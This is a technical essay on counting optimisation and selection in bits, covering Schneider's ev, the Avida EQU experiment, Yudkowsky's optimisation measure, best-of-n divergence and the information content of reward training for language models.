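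Montañez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the evolutionary algorithm was not responsible, because a simpler method, stochastic hill climbing, does better. It changes one random base and keeps the change unless the number of mistakes goes up. Hill climbing needed 10,601 tries on average, compared with 63,568 for ev. (The paper calls it roughly 700 times more efficient, but these counts make it about six times.) Yet hill climbing is also random mutation followed by selection, with a population of one, like the copying and keeping in the coin example. Its better performance therefore doesn't show that selection contributed nothing. Their own list of sources also includes the retention of fitter mutants, which is selection.

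Schneider replied that Marks and his co-authors had considered only the information needed to locate the sites and had never measured the information in the sites themselves, which rises from zero. Marks answered in 2011 that they agreed the genome gains information by extracting it from the environment. This settles whether selection adds information to the genome but leaves open how much of the result the experimenter had supplied.

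Schneider's program supplied the list of positions where binding was useful, and choosing 16 of the 131 available positions takes about 67 bits. It also supplied the form of the recogniser and the rule for counting mistakes. It did not supply the weights, the threshold or the sequences of the sites. Selection found a working combination of these, and Montañez and colleagues estimate that at least 2^432 of the 2^522 possible genomes would work. The sequences keep drifting even after the population has evolved to bind correctly, because the recogniser and its sites can change together.

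It is less certain that real binding sites follow Schneider's prediction. He reports a close match for the sites where *E. coli* begins making proteins, with about 10.2 bits predicted and 10.35 measured. *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification* reports results that contradict the prediction as a general rule. It also questions ev's assumption that a protein either binds or does not, since real proteins bind different sites with different strengths. These objections affect how far the 4-bit figure generalises, but the rise in information under selection and its decay without selection do not depend on the prediction.

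### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida is a software platform in which the organisms are programs that copy themselves. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how a complicated ability evolves. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. There were 26 possible instructions, and copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted them. Each new program took the place of an existing one, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

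A program could speed up its own copying by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The easiest function doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. A program earned nothing for an output unless all 32 digits were right. The only logic operation in the instruction set is NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write has 19 instructions.

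| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 | 34% |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The bottom row is the most important control. Its populations tested more genotypes than those in the top row, an average of about 21 million each compared with 12 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. None of the 50 populations succeeded, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, but the difference from the top row's 46% is far too large to be luck. The middle row covers 36 combinations of missing rewards, with ten populations each. At least one population evolved EQU under every combination, so no single reward was essential.

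Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage back to its ancestor, mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3%, but the 110th disabled the program's ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype. When the researchers undid the 110th mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability, which showed that the harmful mutation had been a prerequisite.

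In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, a harmful mutation came immediately before the one that produced EQU, and in three of those five, EQU depended on the harmful mutation. A population under selection can therefore get past a harmful mutation if the next mutation arrives before the organisms carrying the harmful one die out. The experiment gives no reason to expect a population to get past a long series of them.

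In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have lowered fitness if EQU had carried no reward, usually because it broke a simpler function. Programs built EQU partly by reusing code from simpler functions. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

This dependence matters because the biochemist Michael Behe has argued that evolution cannot readily produce "irreducibly complex" systems, which stop working if they lose any one part. Losing any one of the 35 instructions destroyed EQU. In a 2014 critique, Ewert replied that the parts of such a system must themselves be improbable. He calculated that among the roughly 50 million organisms in an Avida run, chance would assemble a three-part system about once if each part had a probability of 1 in 368. A single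 Avida instruction has a probability of 1 in 26, so Ewert considered it too simple to count as a part.

The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014) objects that this changes Behe's definition, which does not specify how improbable the parts must be. Ewert's threshold also assumes three parts, and this program needed 35. The probability of drawing those 35 instructions at random is 26^−35, or about 3 × 10^−50, which is a surprisal of 165 bits. But as The Panda's Thumb points out, the 23 populations performed EQU in 23 different ways, so this figure is not the improbability of EQU itself. The control gives more direct evidence that chance was not enough, because the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU tested about a billion genotypes between them and never found it.

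### Did the rewards contain the answer?

Ewert also objects that the researchers deliberately chose a function that organisms could build from simpler, rewarded ones. Lenski and colleagues had anticipated the charge that they "stacked the deck". They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that the complex function never evolved without them. This is a good answer if the experiment was meant to test what happens when intermediates are useful. It does not show how often they are useful in nature, which the no-free-lunch theorems also left unsettled.

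Dembski and Marks call the general method "stair-step search" and count its intermediate goals as active information. Their example is a 36-character phrase with a surprisal of 171 bits. Finding two shorter phrases first, and using the letter frequencies of each to search for the next, reduces the total to 142 bits. Skipping the second short phrase reduces it further, to 121 bits. Reaching an intermediate goal adds bits of its own, so it lowers the total only if it saves more than that in later steps. The Avida results are similar in one respect, since populations could do without any single intermediate but still needed some of them.

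Active information can measure how much the rewards for simpler functions helped. If EQU would evolve in at most 6% of populations without them, they supplied at least log2(0.46/0.06) ≈ 3 bits per run. The true figure could be much larger, because nobody knows how rare success would be if only EQU were rewarded. The figure measures a change in the probability of success and does not imply that the table of rewards contained a program for EQU. The table specified which outputs would earn extra speed, and the evolved programs differed from one another and from the one the researchers had written.

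In a separate 2009 analysis, Ewert, Dembski and Marks also looked for sources of active information in Avida's design. According to Montañez and colleagues, the analysis found that a hill climber with a single program used Avida's rewards more efficiently than the evolving population did. As in the ev comparison, both methods select among random changes.

The size of the rewards is a more serious limitation. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford found that no new logic functions evolved in Avida when the fitness effects of mutations were about 7.5% or less. Lenski's rewards ranged from 100% to 3,100%, and few mutations in nature are that beneficial.

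Avida's high mutation rate may explain part of this result. In Lenski's experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of error, and EQU typically depended on 28 instructions. About 7% of offspring would therefore lose the function through replacement errors alone, so a benefit of less than about 7% could not keep it in the population. Mammals have a far lower error rate, so functions with much smaller benefits can persist in them. But this explanation works less well for the simplest functions, which depend on fewer instructions. Nelson and Sanford's result is a good reason not to infer rates of biological evolution from Avida.

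Mirmomeni and colleagues estimated the information in Avida's genomes by checking how every possible single mutation affected a program's fitness. They then used the Price equation, which separates the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to copying errors. Selection for information was strong, selection on program length was weak, and there was no selection on a marker that had no effect on fitness. They conclude that information about a constant environment must increase. Checking mutations one at a time can overstate the amount of information when instructions interact, as in Peck and Waxman's extreme example, so the direction of the change is more certain than the number of bits.

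Avida's designers supplied a program that could copy itself, a set of instructions, a mutation rule and a list of rewards. They didn't supply a program for EQU or rank programs by how closely they resembled one. Of the three experiments, Avida gives the best evidence that selection over random variation can produce a complex solution that no one wrote in advance. It gives no evidence about how copying began, since the starting program could already copy itself.

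### When a language model proposes the changes

In all three programs, mutations occur without regard to whether they will help. Some newer systems replace these mutations with suggestions from a language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a collection of computer programs with their scores. It shows some of the better ones to a language model, which proposes edits, and an automatic test then scores the edited programs. Among other results, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

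The selection in AlphaEvolve resembles Avida's, but the variation does not. The model has learned from a large body of human-written code which changes are likely to make sense. Its contribution can be separated from that of selection. Suppose that, for the same number of tries, random edits succeed with probability p, independent proposals from the model with probability m, and the full system with probability q. Then

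log2(q/p) = log2(m/p) + log2(q/m)

The first term on the right measures what the model's training contributes, and the second measures what repeated selection adds.

Learning even simple facts about language can make the first term large. Dembski and Marks calculate that knowing the letter frequencies of English saves about 0.7 bits per character, or about 20 bits for a typical phrase as long as Weasel's. A model that had memorised *Hamlet* might produce the line on its first attempt. The first term would then be 133 bits and the second zero.

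Measuring what selection contributes requires a control without cumulative selection. AlphaEvolve's developers ran one in which the model always edited the original program and never built on earlier improvements. It did worse than the full system on both problems they tried, so selection contributed something. However, they did not compare the model's edits with random ones, so a good result from AlphaEvolve is much weaker evidence than Avida's about what selection can do with random variation.

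In some later systems, selection determines which variants survive and also changes the language model that proposes new ones. TTT-Discover (2026), for example, continues to train the model during the search, using the scores of the model's proposals as rewards.

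## How is optimisation counted in bits?

Active information measures searches that either hit or miss a target. Most design problems have no such target, only better and worse results. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a measure for these problems that turns any ranking of results into a target.

### Yudkowsky's measure

The number of *bits of optimisation* is minus log2 of the probability that the baseline produces an outcome ranked at least as high, in order of preference, as the one achieved. This probability is the sum of the baseline probabilities of all such outcomes. If all outcomes are equally likely, it is the number of such outcomes divided by the total number. For example, achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes is 2 bits of optimisation, because the baseline has a 2/8 chance of doing at least as well. In Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization*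 (2008), an optimiser with 20 bits of power can hit a target of one in a million.

When outcomes are ranked by fitness and the baseline is uniform, Yudkowsky's measure is log2(Ω/Q), the same formula that approximates reproductive information. A sequence with 17 matches to the key therefore again scores 9.6 bits.

An outcome can score many bits without being the best possible. *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Faster and safer cars are possible, but the Corolla still scores an enormous number of bits because almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a car.

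### The likeness to specified complexity

Yudkowsky's formula has the same form as the core of specified complexity, −log2 P(T|H). If the pattern T is "at least as good as this result" and the chance hypothesis H is the baseline, the two quantities are equal. For example, if we rank Caputo's ballot draws by how often the Democrats came first, Dembski's surprisal and Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation are both about 35.6 bits.

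Dembski counts bits to infer how an outcome arose, so he has to subtract some for the patterns an observer might have noticed and for repeated tries. Yudkowsky counts them to measure how well a process did by a preference ordering he assumes from the start. He makes no such deductions, and one can't tell from his score alone whether a person, a computer or natural selection achieved the result.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky discusses the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He agrees that it wouldn't, but says the argument leaves out natural selection. The rabbit's improbability under random shuffling then measures what selection achieved, just as Kimura used surprisal in 1961.

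Yudkowsky draws one conclusion about origins, that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisation processes. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values, since the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimiser and without one. If any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober made essentially the same objection to Dembski.

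We also need evidence for the preference ordering, because every outcome is at the top of some ordering. Thirty random-looking coin tosses score 30 bits if we suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's test is whether stating the mind's preferences and power shortens the total description of events. A preference for one random sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits to state, which cancels the gain. Algorithmic specified complexity also subtracts the length of the description. If the same 30 tosses came up ten times, the preference would still take about 30 bits to state but would account for 300. Even then, a simpler explanation might be enough. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that always lands heads, which we can describe without supposing that it prefers heads.

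### Best of sixteen

In *best-of-n*, a language model generates n answers to a question, a scoring rule grades them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. There are at least three ways to count this selection in bits, and they give different values. The example here uses n = 16 and assumes that scores vary continuously, so no two answers tie.

Identifying which of 16 equally likely answers won takes log2 16 = 4 bits. The same 4-bit limit applies to a breeder who keeps the best sixteenth of the young.

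The KL divergence measures how much the selection changes the distribution of answers. To calculate it, replace each score by its percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. For a single answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the scores look like. The best of n answers has a percentile below u only if all n answers do, which has probability u^n. The winner's probability density at u is therefore n × u^(n−1), while the baseline density is 1. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities over winners:

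ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

Integrating ln u against the winner's density gives an average of −1/n, so the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 in natural-logarithm units. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to 2.65 bits.

For Yudkowsky's measure, the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the winner is 1 − u, so we need the average of −ln(1 − u). For a single random answer, this quantity exceeds t with probability e^−t. Light bulbs that fail at a constant rate and last a year on average have lifetimes with the same distribution, so the best of 16 answers corresponds to the last of 16 bulbs to fail. The first failure comes after 1/16 of a year on average, the next after another 1/15, and so on until the last bulb, which takes one more year. The total is the 16th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 ≈ 3.381. Dividing by ln 2 converts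 this to 4.88 bits.

| Number of answers | Bits to name the winner | KL divergence (bits) | Average bits of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 | 10.83 |

The KL divergence is below 4 bits because the developer discards the 15 losing answers, and someone who sees only a good answer can't tell whether it was the best of 16 or a lucky single draw. If a machine instead printed all 16 answers and marked the winner, the divergence between correctly marked and randomly marked batches would be exactly 4 bits, since a random mark would land on the winner one time in 16. Deleting the losers leaves 2.65 bits. The other 1.35 bits came from the fact that every loser scored lower than the marked answer.

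Yudkowsky's measure is above 4 bits because it includes luck as well as selection. One answer drawn at random averages 1.44 bits without any selection, since a median answer gets one bit and an exceptional one gets many more. Selecting the best of 16 adds about 3.4 bits. The average is also higher than a typical winner's score. By symmetry, a 17th answer would beat the best of 16 with probability 1/17, and −log2(1/17) is 4.09 bits, but batches with an exceptional winner raise the average to 4.88.

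Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper limit on the divergence, although researchers often treat it as exact. Their simplest example is a model that gives one of two answers, good or bad, with equal probability. As n grows, the selected answer is almost always the good one, so the divergence approaches but never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit. For n = 16, the formula gives 2.65 bits, but the true divergence is just under 1 bit.

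They also show that, when no two answers have the same score, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ in natural-logarithm units, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the upper limit under weaker assumptions and shows that the formula is exact if each answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously. In the coin example, the best match among 1,024 sequences carried 8.3 bits about the key, slightly less than the table's 8.56, because many sequences tie with the same number of matches.

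The KL divergence limits how much better the winning answer can be on average, though none of these figures measures the improvement itself. Mroueh proves that if the scores' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method with a divergence of D (in natural-logarithm units) can raise the average score by more than σ × √(2D). For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.77 if the scores are exactly normal. Because of the square root, doubling the limit takes four times the divergence.

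### Using utilities in place of ranks

*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argues that Yudkowsky's measure shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one, but is only slightly better, is "not one to fear". A commenter replies that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

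mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, looks for a measure that takes the size of improvements into account. It uses *utilities*, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that a consistent agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. The post's test case is someone who gets the second best of three outcomes. This seems a greater achievement if the outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. With equally likely outcomes, Yudkowsky's measure gives log2(3/2) ≈ 0.6 bits in both cases.

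Utilities have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying them all by two, or adding a hundred to each, leaves every choice between gambles the same, so neither change should affect a good measure of optimisation. The post reports that Alex Altair ran into this problem when he tried to define optimisation by the rate at which utility changes. Using the percentage change removes the dependence on the unit but not on the zero point. A rise from 1 to 2 is 100%, but after adding a hundred to each utility, the same rise is from 101 to 102, or about 1%.

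One proposal in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* keeps Yudkowsky's formula but weights each outcome's baseline probability by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. The score is minus log2 of the fraction of the total weighted probability that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the unit or zero point of utility doesn't affect the score.

This proposal does better when a problem has many nearly worthless outcomes. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which 992 are worth almost nothing and 32 are worth about the same large amount, with no two exactly equal. By rank, the best of the nearly worthless outcomes scores about 5 bits and the best outcome overall scores 10. With the weights, the first scores almost zero and the second about 5 bits.

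However, it fails the post's test case. The worst of the three outcomes has a weight of zero, so the other two make up the whole weighted total, and the second best always scores zero. The best outcome's scores are also odd. It scores 0.93 bits if the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, but only 0.14 bits if they are 0, 1 and 10.

The post also notes that the score depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can never happen. Adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility makes the weights of all the possible outcomes nearly equal, so the score approaches Yudkowsky's. The post is wrong that this can make the score arbitrarily low. For example, if the possible outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10, adding an impossible one with utility minus a million raises the best outcome's score from 0.93 to log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

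John Wentworth's approach handles the test case properly. He gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2^utility. The surprisal of an outcome is then a constant minus its utility, so maximising average utility is the same as minimising average surprisal. The second-best outcome is 9 bits better than the worst if the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, but only 1 bit better if they are 0, 1 and 10. However, the extra bits are just the extra units of utility, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* remarks. Doubling all the utilities therefore doubles the bits, so the number of bits depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

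Mroueh's inequality also gives the smallest KL divergence that could produce a given average improvement. With normal scores, best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, which requires a divergence of at least 1.77²/2 ≈ 1.56 nats, or 2.25 bits. The actual divergence of best-of-16 is 2.65 bits. The minimum depends on the size of the improvement but not on the unit of the scores, because the gain is measured in standard deviations. It applies to average results, so it can't score a single outcome.

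Ranking outcomes is enough to describe many optimisers. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that natural selection doesn't calculate average utilities, since random mutations occur and some organisms die. An agent choosing between gambles needs more than a ranking. If it prefers E to D, D to C, and so on down to A, it can't decide from that ordering alone whether to take a 70% chance of D with a 30% chance of B, or a 60% chance of E with a 40% chance of A. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) finds a similar difficulty with performance over time. Ranks can't be meaningfully averaged over a series of states, so one can only pick out a particular state, such as the median or the worst.

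### Effort and the baseline

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two problems. One is to find the number that gives a required sum when added to a known number, which takes a single subtraction. The other is to find true-or-false values that make a complicated logical formula true, and no known method always does this quickly. If each problem has one solution among 2^20 candidates, solving either scores 20 bits, because they are equally hard to solve by guessing.

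The measure also doesn't include the number of tries, so a program that checks every candidate will always find the best one and get the highest possible score. *Optimization* therefore suggests dividing the bits by the resources used, and defines intelligence as efficient optimisation. In the coin example, copying and keeping gains about a third of a bit per copy, while drawing whole sequences blindly gains about 0.00002 bits per draw.

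The baseline is a bigger problem than the number of tries. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the score depends on how few possible worlds are at least as good as the result, the first button scores vastly higher, though both are equally easy to press. The commenter also notes that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. A baseline that reflects the surroundings would account for this, but the commenter thinks that constructing one is "the entire problem". Specified complexity and the search for a search also depend on the choice of baseline.

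### How one observed bit can unlock many

An optimiser can often do better by observing its surroundings before it acts. Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, asked whether observing N more bits could add at most N bits of optimisation. For this question he used a different measure, the number of bits the outcome of an agent's actions reveals about its goal when that goal is chosen at random. An agent that can produce any of eight outcomes on request has 3 bits of control by this measure.

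His first example behaves like a corridor lamp with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Someone who sets one switch without knowing the position of the other cannot control the lamp, which is as likely to be on as off. Learning the other switch's position gives them complete control, so one observed bit adds one bit of optimisation, as the conjecture allows.

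*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) refutes the conjecture with a rule that works like a lock. The rule compares the beginning of an agent's action with something the agent may have observed and, if the two match, copies the rest of the action into the outcome. Suppose the observation is the 20-toss key and the rest of the action is a million bits long. An agent that has seen the key controls all million bits of the outcome, while an agent that has not seen it guesses it about once in a million tries and so controls only about one bit on average.

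Each toss of the key that the agent sees doubles its chance of a match, and therefore the average number of bits it controls. If it knows 19 tosses, it guesses the last toss correctly half the time and controls 500,000 bits on average. Seeing the last toss adds another 500,000 bits. Wentworth took such cases to suggest that one observed bit can roughly double the bits of optimisation. Doubling cannot be the whole rule, because optimisation in the corridor lamp example goes from zero bits to one. Wentworth left the exact upper limit as an open question.

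This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the million bits in the outcome are about the agent's goal, which the agent had before it saw the key. The 20 bits it observed are about the key, and they only let the rest of the action take effect. Similarly, a thief who learns a bank password gains a few dozen bits but can then decide where all the money goes.

The thief must also know which bank the password belongs to and how its accounts work. dr s estimates this extra knowledge with a model in which the world is a string of bits and the laws of nature are a list of simple operations on those bits. The smallest lock, which moves a single bit if two others match, takes three operations that each refer to three positions in the string. In a world of a million bits, a position takes 20 bits to specify, so describing this lock takes 3 × 3 × 20 = 180 bits. An agent needs far fewer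 bits per lock when the same rule applies to many locks, because it only has to learn the rule once.

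## Is reward training a kind of selection, and how many bits does the reward supply?

Best-of-n picks among a model's answers without changing the model. Reward training uses the same kind of grades to change the model, so its next answers come from a different distribution. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual update, the policy gradient, as raising the probability of actions with above-average expected rewards and lowering that of actions below the average. Selection can be described the same way, with fitness in place of reward, and in an idealised case the two processes follow the same equation.

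### The replicator equation

Suppose a model faces a single question. Each possible answer i has a probability p_i and a reward r_i, and training can adjust every probability separately. An update multiplies each probability by e^(η × r_i), where η is a small step size, and then rescales all of them so that they add up to 1. Since e^(η × r_i) is about 1 + η × r_i for small η, the rescaled probability differs from the old one by about

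η × p_i × (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward. This is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary theory, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to that share and to the difference between the type's fitness and the average.

If correct answers earn 1 and all others 0, the average reward is the *pass rate* p, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. The pass rate then changes by η × p × (1 − p) per update. The frequency of an allele with an advantage of η follows the same equation, with generations in place of updates. With η = 0.01, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 99.9% in about 1,400 updates, and an allele with a 1% advantage would need the same number of generations.

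Lewontin's three conditions also hold. The model's answers vary, the scoring rule rewards some more than others, and later answers resemble the more rewarded ones because the update makes such answers more likely. The population here is the model's distribution of answers, and no individual answer survives from one round to the next.

Real training departs from this equation even in the simplest case. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and grades them. It weights the update by each answer's grade minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which one adjustable number determines the pass rate, p. A plain gradient step then changes the pass rate in proportion to [p(1 − p)]^2, not p(1 − p). The extra factor arises because the model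 seldom samples a rare answer, so that answer seldom contributes to the gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the square root of the extra factor, so under GRPO the change is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5.

These exponents matter most for rare answers. Under the replicator equation, reaching a pass rate of 50% takes about 3 times as long from 0.1% as from 10%. With GRPO it takes about 12 times as long, and with the plain gradient about 76 times. Under all three equations, an answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

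The methods also differ in how they treat equally good answers. In the replicator equation, two correct answers with the same reward keep the same ratio while both become more common. Rad and colleagues show that in their model of GRPO, the correct answer that starts out most probable eventually displaces the other correct ones.

A larger difference is that training cannot adjust each of a language model's answers separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. An update that reinforces careful arithmetic on one problem can improve the answers to thousands of others, or worsen answers on an unrelated subject. Alleles can have several effects too, but a population adapting to a swamp does not normally acquire an allele that is useful in the desert.

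Variation also works differently, because mutation changes the genome itself at random, whereas in reward training the randomness is in which answers the model samples. After an answer is graded, calculus gives the direction to move each of the model's parameters to make that answer more or less likely. This direction is computed from the model itself, so the grade doesn't have to supply it, but the grade is still needed to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

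### What a KL penalty does

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to where it started. The penalty is β times the KL divergence of the trained model from a reference model, here the base model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, this penalty discourages giving probability to answers that the reference model would not, and a very large divergence in practice usually means a bug or a broken model.

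The best distribution under this penalty has a simple form. Let

π*(y) = base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where base(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If we rewrite the reward r(y) in terms of π*(y), the quantity that training maximises becomes

average reward − β × KL(π, base) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

for any distribution π. The term β × ln Z does not depend on π, so the maximum is where the last divergence is zero. That is at π = π*, the base model's distribution reweighted by e^(reward/β).

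Repeating the idealised update from the replicator equation also multiplies each base probability by e^(total step size × reward), so the penalised optimum is the distribution that selection would reach after a total step size of 1/β. If the base model's pass rate is 1 in 1,000, β = 0.2 raises the odds of a correct answer by a factor of e^5 ≈ 148, which gives a pass rate of about 13%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10 ≈ 22,000, the pass rate is about 96%, and the distribution is 9.3 bits from the base model. As β approaches zero, the divergence approaches 9.97 bits, the same as for fixing an allele that starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,000.

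GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes with the pass rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives each round's best distribution from the base model, the previous round's model and the previous pass rate. Under mild assumptions, the pass rate converges to a fixed value above the base model's.

### The ceiling on a pass-or-fail reward

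These equations describe where training would go if it could use every answer's exact reward. In practice it has to learn about rewards from samples. A grade of pass or fail is a random variable with probabilities p and 1 − p, so on average it conveys at most its entropy:

H(p) = −p × log2 p − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) shows that the same limit applies to what the parameters can learn. A policy-gradient update multiplies a direction by a number. The direction makes the sampled answer more likely and depends only on the current model and that answer. The number, called the *advantage*, is the reward minus an average. Only the advantage depends on the scoring rule, so by the data processing inequality the update can't carry more information about that rule than the entropy of the advantage.

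Supervised training gives the model a correct answer instead of a grade on its attempt. If the model had assigned that answer probability p, the answer's surprisal is −log2 p bits.

| Pass rate | Ceiling on a pass-or-fail reward (bits) | Surprisal of a shown correct answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
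| 9 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

In the top row, a model needs 100,000 tries on average to get its first pass. The grades on those tries have a total entropy of about 18 bits, slightly more than the 16.6 bits supplied by showing the model an answer. The reward is inefficient here because it spreads about the same number of bits over 100,000 samples.

If we treat the model's probabilities as beliefs about which answer is right, and average over those beliefs, a shown answer is always at least as informative as the reward, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out what grade any attempt would get. The reward seems more informative in the bottom row because H(p) averages over passes and failures, while 0.15 bits is the surprisal in the one case where the likely answer is right.

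A grade can also supply far less information than its maximum. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a label from comparing two answers may have high entropy while carrying almost no information about the reward that people would assign after careful thought. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a poor grader passes 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Half of all answers pass, so the grade has one bit of entropy, but it supplies only 0.12 bits of information about whether an answer is correct.

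A grader that passes 30% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones also gives 0.12 bits. Training on its grades would make the model worse, just as the machine that kept the worst match produced a sequence unlike the key. Rad and colleagues show that whether training improves or worsens a model depends on the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted grades. Its accuracy on separate problems rose when this difference was positive and fell when it was negative. When the difference is zero, the grades have no systematic effect, however many there are.

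### Few bits, but about the task

The gap widens when answers are long. In pretraining, the model gets a signal from every token, or word fragment, while reward training may grade an answer of many thousands of tokens only once. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pretraining supplies at most about 16 bits per token early on, the information needed to pick one token from a large vocabulary, and at most about 3 bits later, when the next token has become more predictable. One grade on a 10,000-token answer supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than 3 bits. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is 3 million times less.

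Oxford AIGI warns that these figures are upper limits, not amounts learned. Scores for partial success could raise the limit for rewards, and much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has little value.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this difference in value to explain why reward training often produces strong gains within as few as ten updates, which pretraining almost never does. It argues that the reward's few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in text concern other things and act as noise for that task. The post accepts that the count of bits is right, and that the reward's low count is why rewards alone could not teach a model language from scratch.

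This explanation is plausible, although the post describes itself as speculative and one of its arguments is weak. The post says that training a model on its own successful answers works less well than reward training, even though it uses every token. But the model wrote those tokens, so the only new information they contain about the task is that these answers were kept and the others discarded. That is at most H(p) bits per answer, the same ceiling as before, so the comparison doesn't show that a method supplying more bits did worse than one supplying fewer.

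### How small can the trained part be?

If rewards supply few bits, a small set of parameters should be able to hold what the model learns from them. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices to each, so training adjusts far fewer numbers. At its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

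In one experiment, the model answered about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each, so the grades supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest LoRA worked as well as training the whole model. But in supervised training on large datasets, small LoRAs fell behind once they seemed to have run out of capacity. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text has a description length of about one bit per token, so the capacity needed for supervised training grows with the number of tokens, not just the number of answers.

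These results match the argument's prediction, but they don't test the ceiling closely. If networks can store two bits per parameter, as an earlier estimate suggests, the smallest adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the rewards could supply. It might therefore have matched full training even if each answer had taught the model several bits. Thinking Machines also limits its claim to policy gradients. A model trained to predict what it will observe, for example, could learn much more from each attempt.

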